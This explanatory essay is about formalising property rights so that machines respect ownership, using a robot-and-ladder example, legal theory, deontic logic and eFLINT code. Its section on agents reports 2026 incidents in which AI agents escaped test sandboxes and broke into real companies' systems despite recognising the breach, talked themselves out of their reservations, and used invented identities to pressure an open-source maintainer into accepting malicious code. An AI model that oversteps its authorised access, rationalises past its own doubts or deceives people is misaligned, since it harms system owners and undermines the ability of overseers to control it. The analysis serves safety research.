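# Formalising property rights so that machines can respect what belongs to others

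## What is the problem, and why does it matter to machine ethics?

Property rights determine who may use a thing, who may exclude others from it, and who may sell it or give it away. Most people respect these rights with little thought, as when they walk past an unlocked bicycle or ask before borrowing a drill. Stating the rights precisely enough for a computer to act on them is much harder. Lawyers, philosophers, logicians and economists have each described parts of them, but nobody has yet produced a complete formal statement.

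The gap matters to machine ethics, the part of artificial intelligence (AI) ethics that deals with making machines behave morally. Mitchell Waldrop coined the term in a 1987 magazine article, though for some years afterwards the subject belonged mostly to science fiction. Researchers first met to discuss building ethics into autonomous systems in 2005. The philosopher James Moor distinguished implicit ethical agents, which behave well because their makers put bad outcomes out of reach, from explicit ethical agents, which work out for themselves what they may do. A lawnmower that cannot leave its owner's garden respects the neighbours' flowerbeds implicitly, which is enough for its job. A machine that runs errands has to move among other people's things, so it cannot be confined in the same way and needs some representation of what belongs to whom.

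Designers can write moral principles into a machine or have it learn them. By 2007 researchers had shown that a machine could learn an ethical principle from examples of people's judgments and act on it, at least in a narrow domain. With either approach, someone has to know what the principle for property should look like.

### Ana's robot and Ben's ladder

Ana owns a robot that is mending her roof. It could finish sooner with a ladder that belongs to her neighbour Ben, who is away. Suppose that, by the robot's measure of benefit, Ana would gain 30 units if it used the ladder and Ben would lose 5 through wear.

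Much of AI theory describes an agent by its utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number. For each available action, the agent multiplies each possible outcome's number by its probability and adds the results, then takes the action with the highest total. Its choices therefore depend on how the designer assigns the numbers. Suppose the designer means well and sets each number to the sum of everybody's benefits minus everybody's losses. Leaving the ladder where it is scores 0 and taking it scores 30 − 5 = 25, so the robot takes it.

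The robot subtracts Ben's loss from Ana's gain, unit for unit, so it is not selfish. But if the ladder were Ana's own, and the 5 units of wear fell on her, the total would still be 25. The robot's calculation gives the same answer whoever owns the ladder, although most people would say that ownership is decisive.

An obvious repair is to count Ben's annoyance as well, but this stops the robot only if Ben is likely enough to find out. Suppose his annoyance would count for 40 units. If he were certain to find out, taking the ladder would score 30 − 5 − 40 = −15, and the robot would leave it alone. But Ben is away, and with a one-in-ten chance of discovery the expected annoyance is 4, so the total is 21 and the robot takes the ladder. It does so whenever the chance of discovery is below 62.5 per cent, and it now has a reason to lower that chance by putting the ladder back exactly as it was.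 The repaired function takes some account of Ben's feelings, but nobody would think a neighbour who behaved this way respected his property.

If Ben had been at home, Ana would have asked him, and he would probably have said yes. That would have given her a licence, which is an owner's permission to use a thing. Ben would still have held the title, which is the standing of being the ladder's owner. The licence would not have changed the ladder, the roof or the wear, so the sum would still have come to 25, but it would have determined whether taking the ladder was all right.

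Perhaps the machine should learn the function instead of having someone write it by hand. In value learning, a machine infers what to pursue from people's behaviour, statements or judgments. A robot that watched Ana's street for a year would see that people hardly ever climb their neighbours' ladders, but it would have to work out why. People might be following a rule about ownership, afraid of being seen, or rarely in need of a ladder. Only the first explanation gives the robot a reason to leave the ladder alone in this case, where it needs the ladder and Ben isn't there to see.

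### Would respect for property be enough?

Some writers on AI safety, the field that tries to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, have treated property as much more important than the ladder suggests. The economist Robin Hanson argued in 2009 that people should care more about whether future robots obey a shared law than about whether they hold the right values. He thought that his law and economics students and the experts at a workshop he attended had both missed this main point. The students had told him that they wanted weak, short-lived, low-status robots, while the experts were happy with powerful robots as long as they had the right values.

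Hanson asked his readers to imagine having to move to another country. Few would choose one by its inhabitants' answers to a survey of values. They would want a place where their skills earned something, goods were cheap, and they and their livelihoods were safe. While robots are about as capable as people, the same reasoning favours robots that are able and law-abiding, because they make good trading partners. It matters little what such robots want if they get it through exchanges that both sides accept. Once robots are far more capable, people have little left to sell. They are then like pensioners choosing where to retire, who need the locals to leave their savings alone. If the robots keep the peace among themselves by the same law that protects people's holdings, Hanson expected those holdings to buy a comfortable place in a very rich world.

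Richard Bruns, who also taught economics, proposed an extreme version of this idea. If an AI had an absolute respect for property and refused to use or alter anything unless someone had given it ownership, people should be safe from it whatever its goals. Bruns mentioned this at the end of a different proposal, a rule against any action that makes the universe much simpler to describe (killing a person, for instance, destroys the most complex structure known). He wanted the AI to follow both rules, so even he did not rely on property alone.

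Taken literally, Bruns's rule stops Ana's robot from mending the roof, because the roof belongs to Ana. It also stops the robot from using the ladder Ben has lent, because Ben still owns it, and even from crossing the pavement to ask. Bruns presumably meant to allow use with permission, which is the sensible reading, but it raises the questions that the short rule seemed to avoid: whose permission counts, for which uses, and what a machine should assume when nobody has said anything.

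The best argument for preferring law to values is probably that outsiders can check compliance with the law. A sympathetic reader of Hanson's pointed to companies, which already know and can do more than any single person. An inspector can find out, with some effort, whether a firm gave its staff the toilet breaks the law requires, but nobody can find out whether its policy on breaks is close to the best one by some agreed set of human values. The difference is greater with a machine cleverer than its overseers, because they cannot predict its plans and so cannot tell whether a strange plan has a good or bad purpose. The machine's builders may trust its values, but everyone else has to take their word for it. Outsiders can more easily hold a machine to a simple promised behaviour.

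Hanson's readers had several replies. One was that engineers who can build a machine to obey the law can presumably build it to value other things too, so they need not stop at obedience. Another was that trade with the world economy is worth a great deal, but people would gain far more from an economy devoted above all to pleasing its human customers. A robot that only respects property would leave Ben's ladder alone, but it would have no reason to help him if he fell off it. A third reader worried about power, arguing that markets have stayed fair only where something stopped the strongest players from bending the rules, and that a law would protect nobody's savings if a single dominant machine could rewrite it.

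The strength of these replies depends on two empirical questions, how fast machines improve and how hard property is to specify. If a single system outgrows all of human society almost at once, the values its builders gave it determine nearly everything, as Hanson's sympathetic reader conceded. Rules that many parties can check and enforce matter more if machines improve by steps and no single one dominates for a long time. The objection "If you can build in obedience, build in kindness as well" is strong if the two are equally difficult, but much weaker if respect for property turns out to be a small and well-defined target. If a machine needs most of human common sense to tell a borrowed ladder from a stolen one, the proposal has no advantage over teaching the machine human values outright.

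Hanson's pensioner also has savings. A rule that protects property does little for someone who has none, and a machine that followed that rule perfectly could let that person starve.

### Agents on other people's machines

AI agents, language models that act through software over many steps, now work on computers that belong to many different people. In 2026, several developers and testers disclosed that agents had entered or used systems without the owners' permission.

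The largest of these cases came to light in July. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how models in an internal cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment. They entered parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure, a customer's application on the cloud platform Modal, and the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They obtained a limited amount of Hugging Face's private data. One agent wrote in its reasoning that the attack was "arguably unauthorized", but carried on for the sake of the goal.

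None of these models has an explicit utility function, but their case closely resembles that of Ana's robot, with a passing score in place of the 30 units. OpenAI found that probing of out-of-bounds systems became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model involved, and that training then reinforced this behaviour. This may have contributed to the break-in. The agents had misunderstood how OpenAI scored the test, and their trespassing gained them nothing.

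The agents apparently understood that the servers belonged to someone else. Two staff members of METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research examined the agents' records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 700 agents joined the attack. In the transcripts they sampled, the investigators found many agents acknowledging that Hugging Face lay outside their task, and none concluding that the attack was part of it. One agent declined to take part. Another avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines but kept using the access it had. Such reservations rarely changed what the agents did. One explained why it was continuing: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

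Among themselves, the same agents had something much like property. They named an "owner" for a shared file or a piece of work, posted a "hold" when others should keep off, and often respected these claims. In one episode, a file disappeared while its owner was silent. A second agent had a spare copy, but before restoring it, the agent looked for a precedent, announced a countdown and waited for objections. The owner later returned and thanked it. Other holds worked badly, as when one agent gave its peers about forty seconds to object to a risky plan. Still, METR judged that the agents often followed the conventions in reasonable ways. They did not treat owners outside the group with the same care. One agent that had obtained credentials for an outside cloud service noted that none of its peers had placed a hold on them, and concluded that it was free to see what they gave access to. METR's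 team relied for much of the reading on AI tools that it calls often unreliable, so the frequencies are rough. The individual episodes are stronger evidence, and they suggest that these agents could follow rules of ownership well enough but applied them only to one another when they should also have applied them to outsiders.

After OpenAI's first disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found cases that look different. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports six runs in which Claude models entered the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told the models that everything within reach was a simulation, but a misconfiguration made this false. Similarly, if Ana's robot were told that the whole street was a film set and every ladder a prop, it would take Ben's ladder without showing any disrespect for property.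 Anthropic therefore classes the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure.

That excuse fits some of the runs better than others. In four of them, the model Opus 4.7 broke into the systems of a real company that had the same name as the fictional target, and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of the company's data. It recognised at some point in all four runs that the company was real, but never stopped for that reason. The model Mythos 5 wrote that its plan would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, then convinced itself that the internet was fake and gained access to a security company's systems. An internal research model broke into a third company's application, but stopped when it realised that the target was real. Anthropic hopes this reflects a trend, since the newest model behaved best, but cautions that three isolated incidents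 are not a controlled comparison.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found problems in its own tests on 28 July. According to its *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. Anyone may read such a project and suggest changes, but only its maintainers may accept them. The agent used invented identities to press a maintainer to accept the code, and the maintainer refused. AISI had switched off some of the usual safeguards and deliberately allowed internet access. It cannot yet say how likely such conduct is elsewhere, or when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people.

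AISI has found no real-world harm from the incident but still treats it as serious. An agent that only added up damage would have trouble seeing why. Much of what went wrong in these cases resembles the 5 units of wear on the ladder, because somebody used a thing without asking, even though the owner still has it and it is perhaps barely damaged.

More cases have surfaced since. Fortune (2026) reported in September that a group of OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki site earlier in the year, which OpenAI confirmed only after Reuters published the story. According to The Decoder, METR has also documented dozens of incidents of agents misbehaving across the major AI companies, though some may not involve other people's property.

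### Respecting property and owning it

Whether machines should respect property is a separate question from whether they should own any. Salib and Goldstein (2026), a legal scholar and a philosopher, argue that AIs should be able to hold property and make contracts, as corporations do, because this would lower the risk of conflict with people. Hanson's trading robots would need something like this, but Ana's robot does not. It owns nothing and is itself one of Ana's belongings, yet it can still do right or wrong by Ben. Giving it property of its own would not teach it to leave Ben's ladder alone, since people who own property sometimes steal. To respect Ben's property, it needs some understanding of what makes the ladder his and what follows from that.

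## What does owning something consist of, and can logic state it?

A lawyer explaining what makes the ladder Ben's would probably start by listing what Ben may do with it and what other people may not. The best-known list comes from a 1961 essay by A. M. Honoré, an Oxford legal scholar. He named eleven standard incidents of ownership, the separate rights, powers and duties that it normally includes, and Ben's ownership of the ladder includes all of them. Hugh Breakey goes through the eleven in an encyclopedia article included in the collection *An Introduction to the Modern Philosophy of Property*.

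| Incident | On the ladder |
|---|---|
| Right to possess | Ben may keep it in his shed, under his own control |
| Right to use | He may climb it when he likes |
| Right to manage | He decides who else may climb it, and how |
| Right to the income | If he rents it out, the rent is his |
| Right to the capital | He may saw it up for firewood |
| Right to security | Nobody can make themselves its owner against his will |
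| Transmissibility | He can sell it or give it away |
| Absence of term | His ownership has no expiry date |
| Prohibition on harmful use | He may not drop it on Ana's greenhouse |
| Liability to execution | A court can have it sold to pay his debts |
| Residuary character | When a loan of it ends, the full use of it comes back to him |

A robot that only needs to borrow the ladder can ignore most of this. The right to manage matters because Ben exercises it when he gives a licence, and the residuary character explains why he keeps his title after giving it. Honoré was describing the standard case, so an owner can lack some of the items. If Ben has rented the ladder out until Christmas, he still owns it, even though he cannot climb it or keep it in his shed until then. Most later theorists drop the ban on harmful use from the list, because nobody may damage greenhouses with a ladder, whether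 or not they own it.

### Hohfeld's eight positions

The word "right" in Honoré's list covers several different relations. Wesley Hohfeld, an American legal scholar, had complained in 1913 that lawyers reasoned badly because they used "chameleon-hued words" like it. He replaced the single word with eight positions. Each position is one person's side of a legal relation. Its correlative is the other person's side, and its opposite is what the first person has when the position is missing. Hohfeld wrote "right" and "no-right" where many later writers use "claim" and "no-claim", though he thought "claim" was perhaps the best synonym for "right".

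| Position | Who holds it | Correlative | Opposite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | Ben, that the robot leave the ladder alone | Duty | No-claim |
| Duty | The robot, to leave it alone | Claim | Privilege |
| Privilege | Ben, to climb his own ladder | No-claim | Duty |
| No-claim | Ana, who cannot demand that Ben stay off it | Privilege | Claim |
| Power | Ben, to license the robot | Liability | Disability |
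| Liability | The robot, whose duty Ben can lift | Power | Immunity |
| Immunity | Ben, whose claim Ana cannot lift | Disability | Liability |
| Disability | Ana, who cannot license anyone to use it | Immunity | Power |

A court would put the robot's duty on Ana, because a robot is not a legal person. But a designer still has to say what the robot must do, so it makes sense to write the duty as the robot's. *A Top-Level Language-Biased Legal Ontology*, by Shaheed, Yip and Cunningham, similarly widens its category of persons to include electronic agents and organisations.

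Hohfeld warned that a privilege of doing something excludes only a duty *not* to do it. Suppose Ben has promised a neighbour that he will clear her gutters with the ladder on Saturday. He then has both a privilege of using the ladder and a duty to use it. A program that treated any duty about the ladder as the opposite of the privilege would report a contradiction where there is none.

A privilege also brings no automatic protection. Ben's licence frees the robot from its duty to keep off, but it does not by itself oblige Ben to pass the ladder over the fence, or mean that he wrongs anybody by taking it back. Hohfeld thought that whether such further claims should exist was a question of justice and policy, which analysing the words could not settle.

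The distinction between having a power and being free to exercise it is the easiest to get wrong. Suppose Ben has promised his sister never to lend the ladder to Ana, then lends it to Ana anyway. He has wronged his sister, but the loan is valid and the robot may climb the ladder. Hohfeld's own example is a landowner who has contracted not to sell to a certain buyer but still has the power to make the sale. The robot needs to check whether Ben's consent can change its duty. If it instead checked whether Ben was free to consent, it would reject a valid loan.

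### One right or many?

If Ben had hired the ladder from a shop, the hire contract would bind only Ben and the shop. Ownership also binds those who have never dealt with the owner, including the robot. Critics have objected that Hohfeld's relations cannot capture this because they always hold between two parties. Markovich, Pedersen and Slavkovik (2026), in *Understanding Privacy By Formalizing It*, reply that Hohfeld dealt with this in the second part of his essay, where he distinguished "paucital" rights, which hold against particular people, from "multital" rights, each of which is a long series of similar relations between one right-holder and everyone else. They borrow an example from the legal philosopher Nigel Simmonds, in which a landowner has the same claim against your mother, his own employer and the Bishop of Ely. Ben likewise has a separate claim against each person in the world.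 When he licenses the robot to use the ladder, he gives up one of these claims and keeps the rest.

Bundle theorists hold that ownership consists only of relations like these, so a person's property is the sum of the separate entitlements, or "sticks", that the law happens to give that person. They doubt that one idea fits all of modern property, which includes fishing rights, brand names and company shares. Some also have a political reason. A strong, unified notion of ownership seems to stand in the way of taxes and environmental rules, so they would rather have lawmakers decide on each stick separately. If several people hold sticks in the same thing, bundle theorists see no point in asking who really owns it.

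Critics found this too loose. *Back to Bundles* (2014) describes their complaint that it would be odd if the right to possess a thing and the right to sell it went together only by accident. Honoré's list supports both sides, because each incident can serve as a stick, but owners of umbrellas and cars have the full set in many countries. James Penner argued in 1997 that property is fundamentally a right to exclude others from things, which rests on people's interest in using them. He gave the example of a person walking through a car park, who knows not to touch the cars even if they don't know who owns them, how many owners there are, or which cars are on loan.

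Thomas Merrill and Henry Smith, two American property scholars, also treat exclusion as central. Smith (2012), in *Property as the Law of Things*, calls the bundle of rights "hardly a theory of property at all". He compares property with traffic law, where a highly complex theory of traffic flow may still lead to the conclusion that drivers should simply stop at red lights, whatever is coming the other way. Smith (2015), in *The Economics of Property Law*, says that rights to things "chunk together" the features of a thing, the activities it allows and the people who must keep off, so that the law doesn't have to deal with each separately.

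For a street with 200 things in it, 50 people besides each owner, and ten kinds of use, a full table of who may do what to what has 200 × 50 × 10 = 100,000 entries, and each new kind of use adds more. The exclusion view suggests giving a machine a single rule instead, roughly "leave alone anything that is not Ana's, unless its owner has said yes". Ana's robot could follow this without knowing whether Ben bought the ladder or inherited it, and would need to find out who he is only to ask his permission.

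The rule also explains why the sum in the ladder case came out wrong. Jeremy Waldron describes private property in *An Introduction to the Modern Philosophy of Property* as a system in which the owner decides what happens to a thing and owes nobody an explanation, even if someone else needs it more. The robot's 30 units against Ben's 5 are a good reason to ask Ben, but they don't give the robot the right to decide what happens to the ladder.

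The short rule is meant for strangers. If Ana tells the robot to sell a ladder that she has only rented, a rule to leave other people's things alone is poor guidance, because she has possession and use of the ladder but no power to sell it. The rule doesn't fit shared rights well either, such as a village's right to fish a stream. A machine that manages things on somebody's behalf therefore needs some of the sticks in the bundle. Honoré's and Hohfeld's vocabularies can be combined to describe them. *‘Standard Jural Relations of Ownership’* restates Honoré's incidents as Hohfeldian relations and separates those that hold against the world from those that hold against particular people.

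### From "ought" to "owes"

Standard deontic logic, the basic logic of obligation, has an operator O for "it ought to be that". *The Order of Physical Law* (Sichelman 2025) traces the field to Ernst Mally in 1926 and G. H. von Wright in 1951. In the usual interpretation, some possible worlds count as acceptable, and O*p* is true when *p* holds in every acceptable world. There is always at least one acceptable world, so no two obligations can contradict each other. Something is permitted when there is no obligation against it, so "*p* is permitted" is written ¬O¬*p*. If *t* stands for "the robot takes the ladder", the robot's obligation not to take it is O¬*t*.

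This small system can produce a contradiction when somebody breaks a rule. Suppose the robot ought not to take the ladder. If it doesn't take it, it ought not to leave a note of apology (*n*); if it does, it ought to leave one. The robot then takes the ladder. A natural way to write this is O¬*t*, O(¬*t* → ¬*n*), *t* → O*n*, and *t*. The first two formulas imply that the robot takes nothing and leaves no note in any acceptable world, so O¬*n*. The last two imply O*n*. Some acceptable world would then have to contain both a note and no note. The philosopher Roderick Chisholm published a puzzle of this form in 1963. It matters for property because so many property rules concern what to do after a breach.

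The plain operator also doesn't specify who owes the duty or to whom. If a vandal snaps the ladder, he has wronged Ben and nobody else, which O¬*t* cannot express. Markovich and her co-authors use a directed operator, written here as O(robot→Ben), which means "the robot has a duty towards Ben that". A privilege is the corresponding absence of a duty. They express a right against everyone by joining such relations with "and", one for each other agent.

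Directed duties can conflict without producing a logical contradiction. A robot may have a duty to Ana to finish her roof by Friday and a duty to Ben not to touch his ladder, even if it can't fulfil both. Each duty has its own set of acceptable worlds, so both formulas can be true together. This describes the robot's situation well but doesn't settle what the robot should do. For this reason, Rong and Ding (2025), in *A discrete-time temporal deontic STIT logic based on interpreted systems*, label duties only with the person who bears them. They argue that adding the beneficiary gains little without principles for combining duties to different people into one overall "ought", and they leave those principles for another occasion.

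### Who does what

Duties are about acts, so the next ingredient is an operator for action. Write E(robot) *m* for "the robot sees to it that *m*", where *m* is "someone moves the ladder". The place of the word "not" then makes a great deal of difference:

`O(robot→Ben) ¬E(robot) m`: the robot must not move the ladder.

`O(robot→Ben) E(robot) ¬m`: the robot must see to it that nobody moves the ladder.

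Only the first is ordinary respect for property. The second would make the robot a guard.

In the 1960s and 1970s the Swedish philosopher Stig Kanger, followed by Lars Lindahl, combined obligation and action to work out every position a person could be in. In the ladder example, the robot can move the ladder, prevent anyone from moving it, or do neither. Each option may be permitted or not, which gives 2³ = 8 combinations, but at least one option must always be permitted, so seven remain. Until Ben says yes, the robot may stay passive or warn off a thief but may not move the ladder. Once he does, it may do any of the three.

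With two agents, the robot and Ana, there are 3 × 3 = 9 joint courses of action. Two are impossible because one agent would move the ladder while the other prevented it from being moved. Any non-empty set of the remaining seven could be permitted, which gives 2⁷ − 1 = 127 positions. Marek Sergot, a computer scientist, later extended the theory to any number of agents and wrote a program that generates the positions and lets a user narrow them down by answering questions. A vague regulation about who "may" do something often fits dozens of positions.

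STIT ("sees to it that") logics supply the missing definition of seeing to something. They model time as branching into histories that share a past and divide in the future. At each moment every agent has some options, and choosing one rules out some histories. An agent sees to it that *m* when *m* is true in every history its choice leaves open. Agents choose independently, so every combination of their options is possible. The robot that leaves the ladder on Ben's drive has therefore not seen to it that the ladder stays there, because a passer-by could still take it away.

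Rong and Ding add obligations and time to this account. At each moment, one or more of an agent's options count as allowed. Their discussion of privilege shows how easily a formula can get permission wrong. One candidate definition of "the robot may see to it that *m*" is that the robot has no duty to see to it that not-*m*. But this was already true before Ben agreed to anything, since the robot never had to guard the ladder. A robot using that definition would treat moving the ladder as permitted from the start. The better definition is that the robot has no duty to refrain from moving the ladder itself.

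### How a yes changes a duty

If the robot takes the ladder without asking, it changes the facts from compliance to violation, and the rule remains as it was. If Ben says yes, he changes the rule. Sichelman calls relations of the first kind, claims and duties, first-order. Powers are second-order. He writes A r B for "A has a strict right against B" and A ~r B when A has none. Ben's permission turns "Ben r robot (robot not use ladder)" into "Ben ~r robot (robot not use ladder)". As he points out, standard deontic logic has nothing that could bring this about, so any change in the rules has to come from outside. (Most of his paper goes on to apply the idea to quantum measurement, an application that ownership can do without.)

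Andrew Jones and Sergot proposed a widely used treatment in 1996, in which one act can *count as* another within an institution. Ben's nod counts as granting a licence under the law of his street, but Ana's nod does not. This keeps the physical act separate from its legal effect, as Hohfeld wanted.

Rong and Ding try to define a legal power with the tools already in their logic. Ben has a power if some option open to him guarantees that the legal relation will be different at the next moment. They admit that choosing the *next* moment is somewhat arbitrary, because the effect might come later. They also doubt the definition because "open to him" means physically open, and a person can have a legal power without being physically able to use it. Ben can't agree to lend his ladder while he is under anaesthetic, for example, but he still has the power to lend it. They suggest an alternative,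 under which the new relation follows whenever Ben performs a certain act, and concede that other analyses draw finer distinctions.

In their system, nothing an agent does at a given moment can change anyone's duties at that same moment. Permission therefore has to come before use, and a robot could not take the ladder while Ben was still giving permission. They prove that the logic is decidable, meaning that a procedure can determine in finite time whether any given formula is valid. That time may still be very long, since other researchers have shown that for a closely related logic the worst-case time grows as an exponential of an exponential.

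### McCarty's owner

L. Thorne McCarty wanted a definition of ownership that a computer could use. In the 1970s he wrote a program for American corporate tax law, and he later designed a Language for Legal Discourse. In *Ownership*, McCarty (2002) asks whether work in computing can contribute to the legal philosophy it draws on. He suggests that it can help explain how abstract property rights, which are not tied to any material object, came about.

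Shaheed and colleagues restate his definition in formulas, using the terms *forbidden*, *obligatory* and *enabled*, where *enabled* means that an act can take effect. Under this definition, other people are forbidden to do anything to Ben's ladder, whether the act would harm or benefit him. Ben is not forbidden to use the ladder in ways that are bad for others, and he has no duty to use it for their good. Only Ben is enabled to change the legal relations around it.

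The first part rightly stops the robot from repainting Ben's ladder as a surprise. The second, taken literally, is too permissive because it would let Ben drop the ladder on the greenhouse. Each formula has a place for conditions, which the restatement omits for brevity, and those conditions would have to include a good deal of property law. Shaheed and colleagues object instead that people disagree about which acts are beneficial or harmful and that the answer changes with the context.

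They also had a problem with *enabled*. In their example, John sells a car to Mary, takes it back, drives it to Paris and sells it again to Mike. On McCarty's definition the second sale cannot happen, since John no longer owns the car. That is correct in law, but it makes John's wrongdoing hard to describe. They therefore replaced "not enabled" with "forbidden", with the drawback that a sale can then happen and transfer nothing, and said that a finer representation would be needed in the long run. A robot certainly needs one, because if Ana "sells" Ben's ladder to a passer-by, the robot has to know both that she shouldn't have done it and that the ladder still belongs to Ben.

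### The ladder in code

Researchers have since built individual legal ideas into small programming languages. *Programming Languages and Law* (2022) gives several examples, including Orlando, which handles legal interests that follow one another, and Catala, which has defaults and exceptions. eFLINT, from the University of Amsterdam, aims to be more general. *Reflections on the design, applications and implementations of the normative specification language* (van Binsbergen, Esterhuyse and Müller, 2026) explains that its building blocks are facts, acts, duties and events, and that each act moves the system from one state to the next.

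In the notation of the previous pages, the ladder case needs a duty with two ways out:

`(¬licence ∧ ¬danger) → O(robot→Ben) ¬E(robot) used`

Ben's yes counts as making *licence* true, and nobody else's does. *Danger* is the one exception, for when a life is at risk. A sketch in eFLINT could look like this:

```
Fact person  Identified by String
Fact thing   Identified by String
Fact owner   Identified by person * thing
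Fact licence Identified by person * thing
Bool life-at-risk

Act use Actor person Related to thing
  Holds when owner(person, thing)
          || licence(person, thing)
          || life-at-risk()

Act say-yes Actor person Related to person2, thing
  Holds when owner(person, thing)
  Creates licence(person = person2, thing = thing)
          When owner(person, thing)

Physical lift Actor person Related to thing
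  Syncs with use(person, thing)

+person(Ana). +person(Ben). +person(Robot).
+thing(Ladder). +owner(Ben, Ladder).

lift(Robot, Ladder).          // violation
say-yes(Ana, Robot, Ladder).  // violation, no licence
say-yes(Ben, Robot, Ladder).  // licence
lift(Robot, Ladder).          // no violation
```

The last declaration links a physical movement to its legal meaning, so lifting the ladder also counts as using it. The robot can lift the ladder at any point, but doing so is only sometimes lawful. Many of the agents that broke into Hugging Face's servers in July missed this difference between what they could do and what they were allowed to do, or noticed it and continued anyway.

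The repetition in *say-yes* is deliberate, because in eFLINT an act performed without permission raises a violation but still has its effects. Without the final "When owner", Ana's fake permission would raise a violation but still give the robot a valid licence. The first condition determines whether she may say yes, and the second determines whether saying yes has any effect. Shaheed and colleagues had to give up this finer distinction.

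Unlike the licence, the exception applies without anyone exercising a power. If Ana slips and hangs from the gutter, the robot may take the ladder. Sichelman treats such cases as first-order relations with a condition attached, because anyone can state them in advance. The sketch makes this exception too broad. While *life-at-risk* is true, every person may use every thing, so the robot could take Ben's car as well. A programmer could add that the thing must be necessary for the rescue, but would then have to define "necessary".

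The code also doesn't record who is owed the obligation to leave the ladder alone. eFLINT uses "duty" only for obligations to do something, such as returning the ladder by nightfall, and gives each duty a holder and a claimant. The obligation to leave the ladder alone appears only as a missing permission, which has no claimant. A robot that needed to know whom to apologise to would have to look up the owner separately.

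The programmer must also decide how the robot should handle missing information. By default, eFLINT treats any unrecorded fact as false. If Ben told Ana yesterday that she could have the ladder but nobody told the robot, it will leave the ladder alone, which is the safer mistake. The programmer can instead declare a type of fact "open", and the system then stops with an error when it needs to know whether such a fact is true and nobody has recorded the answer. At that point, Ana's robot should ask whether she may have the ladder.

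eFLINT's designers base their account on eleven software systems that use it. Most are experiments in a laboratory or a realistic test environment, and one is in operational use. Makers of AI agents have taken up little of this work so far. Boer and Sileno (2018), in *Anchoring Distributed Agency*, a chapter they revised in 2026, find surprisingly little of the research on rule-governed software agents in today's agentic AI.

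### When does a hunter own the fox?

As written, the code stops the robot from picking up a fallen branch in the woods, because nobody owns the branch and so nobody can license its use. Allowing the use of anything without an owner would fix this, but if the code treats unrecorded facts as false, it would also let the robot take any ladder whose owner isn't recorded. Unowned things can also become owned, and witnesses sometimes disagree about when that happened.

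*Pierson v. Post*, which a New York court decided in 1805, is the classic example. Lodowick Post was chasing a fox with his hounds across unowned land. Jesse Pierson saw the chase, killed the fox and carried it off. The facts were not in dispute on appeal, so the court had to decide whether a hunter in hot pursuit already possesses the animal. The majority held that he does not, at least until he has mortally wounded or trapped it, because a looser test would cause many quarrels. Judge Livingston dissented, arguing that pursuit with a reasonable prospect of success should be enough, because foxes are a pest and few people would get up at dawn to hunt them if a bystander could take the fox at the last minute.

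Both judges could have accepted every formula in this section. They agreed that an owner has claims against everyone and that possession of a wild animal makes a person its owner, but they disagreed about whether the word "possession" applied. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called this feature of legal language "open texture", meaning that a term has clear cases and borderline cases that its meaning doesn't decide. Sichelman distinguishes open texture from ordinary ignorance, where the law has an answer but people lack the facts. With open texture, full knowledge of the law and the facts would still leave the answer open until a court used its power to choose.

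Researchers in AI and law have returned many times to *Pierson*, the fox case. In 1993 Donald Berman and Carole Hafner criticised programs that compared a new case with old ones only by their factual features. They set *Pierson* beside two other disputes over uncaught animals. In *Keeble v. Hickeringill*, the owner of a duck pond won against a neighbour who had scared off the ducks with gunfire. In *Young v. Hitchens*, a fisherman had almost closed his net around a shoal when a rival went in and took the fish, and the fisherman lost. Counting similarities between the cases is a poor way to predict these results. Berman and Hafner argued that a program also has to represent the purposes judges aim to serve, such as keeping rules clear or protecting people who are earning a living.

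Trevor Bench-Capon and Giovanni Sartor turned this into a working method in 2003. Each feature of a case favours one side and promotes some value. For example, the fact that the plaintiff had not caught the animal favours the defendant and promotes certainty, while the fact that he was earning his living favours the plaintiff and promotes useful work. A past decision shows which values the court ranked higher, and a program can build a theory that accounts for the precedents and apply it to the next case. Usually, more than one theory can account for them. The researchers could compare theories for coherence, but someone still had to choose the features and assign values to them.

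Van Binsbergen and colleagues accept the same limit for eFLINT. A person has to interpret the rule and decide which legal description fits the facts, and either step can be disputed in court. After that, the program's assessment is unambiguous. Suppose Ana's robot finds the ladder beside Ben's bins on collection day. It has a rule for things that belong to Ben and could have one for things he has thrown away. Before applying either rule, it has to decide whether Ben has abandoned the ladder or only put it down for a moment.

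## Why can ownership not be read off the state of the world?

With a good camera, Ana's robot could learn a lot about the ladder beside the bins, but not whether Ben has thrown it away. That depends on what he did and intended when he put it there. Ownership always depends on the past in this way, which is a problem for any agent that judges its options only by how the world will look afterwards.

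### Three histories, one ladder

Suppose the ladder is leaning against Ana's wall on Friday evening. Ben may have given it to her or lent it to her until Sunday, or the robot may have taken it while he was out. In every case, the ladder is in the same place and has the same scratches.

| History | Where the ladder is | Who has the title | Licence for Ana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gift | Against Ana's wall | Ana | Not needed |
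| Loan | Against Ana's wall | Ben | Until Sunday |
| Theft | Against Ana's wall | Ben | None |

Let a history *h* be a sequence of states and acts, and let end(*h*) be its last state. An agent that cares only about how things turn out has a utility function *u* over states, so it scores a history by *u*(end(*h*)). Here

`end(gift) = end(loan) = end(theft) = s`

so all three histories score *u*(*s*), whatever numbers the designer chose. But owner(gift) is Ana and owner(theft) is Ben. A function cannot give two answers for one input, so no function of *s* alone gives the ladder's owner.

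The three states may differ in what Ben remembers, but his memory cannot stand in for the history, because the ladder is still his if he forgets that he lent it. If the laws of physics are reversible, a complete description of every particle would fix the whole past, but no robot has such a description. Even with one, a utility function that reconstructed the past and checked whether Ben had agreed would be evaluating the history.

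Scoring every moment instead of only the last one doesn't help either. Suppose the robot earns *n* units when Ben nods and 25 units later if it can use the ladder. Taking the ladder then adds 25 units whether or not Ben has nodded, and no choice of *n* changes that. For the robot to respect property, the value of taking the ladder must depend on whether Ben nodded earlier.

### Nozick's chain of title

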